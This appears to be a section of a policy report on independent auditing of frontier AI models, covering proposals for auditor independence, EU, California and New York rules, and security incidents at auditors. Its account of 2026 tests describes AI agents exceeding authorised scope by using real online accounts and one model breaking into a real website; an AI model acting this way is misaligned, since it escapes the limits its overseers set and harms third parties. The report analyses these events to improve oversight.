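Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This matters for METR's judgement that the risk of misalignment from July's models was low, because that judgement depended on what the models could not yet do. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body to inspect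 the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies.

Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could win business under such a scheme, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. The proposals are still sensible, but the overlap shows how small the field is. If its members share assumptions, agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it seems, as are matching results from laboratories that share a faulty detector.

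### What the law requires

No law yet gives an outside evaluator of an AI company the powers of a bank examiner. The most detailed rules on access are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

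The code includes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Signatories may not sue such evaluators or close their accounts, provided the evaluators avoid deliberately disrupting the service, misusing private data or endangering the public. The protection covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its published criteria. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. Even that delay could take up much of the time before a newer model appears, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra only about two months after ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

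American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to explain how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far those assessors were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer that removes material from its published safety documents must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

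SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But METR evaluators embedded at a developer are not the developer's employees, even if they have similar access, so they cannot count on that protection. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in 2027, takes much the same approach as SB 53 and does not require independent audits either.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Under that wording, a company can decide whom to invite and what to show them. OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors. But he points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger September promise,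 which the pilots do not meet.

American testers without a contract have little protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, but say these should not create a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody has to pay.

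### When a test causes harm

That concern became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when two outside organisations lost control of tests involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) described both incidents in August. In one, the UK government's AISI had told AI agents to attack simulated networks. It had switched off the models' cybersecurity filters and given them internet access so that they could act like real attackers. In 19 cases the agents went beyond what AISI had authorised, for example by using real online accounts and services. Two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

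At the security company Irregular, the models were not supposed to have internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them. In one exercise, the imaginary target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data.

Outside testers need the safeguards off to measure the model's abilities instead of its filters. They can reduce this risk by isolating the test properly, checking that no imaginary target shares its name with a real one, and watching the agents while they work. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but that was three days after the test began.

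OpenAI said it would review how it handles outsiders' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how those outsiders monitor tests and report incidents. This is reasonable, but it also gives the company more control over which tests take place. A developer could refuse an awkward test on safety grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was genuine. Holding the company's own tests to the same rules would help guard against this. OpenAI linked the two incidents to the earlier one involving Hugging Face, which Apollo traces to a stage of development much earlier than final testing.

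Auditors also become targets when they hold companies' secrets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

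METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means few colleagues can check the researchers' conclusions before publication.
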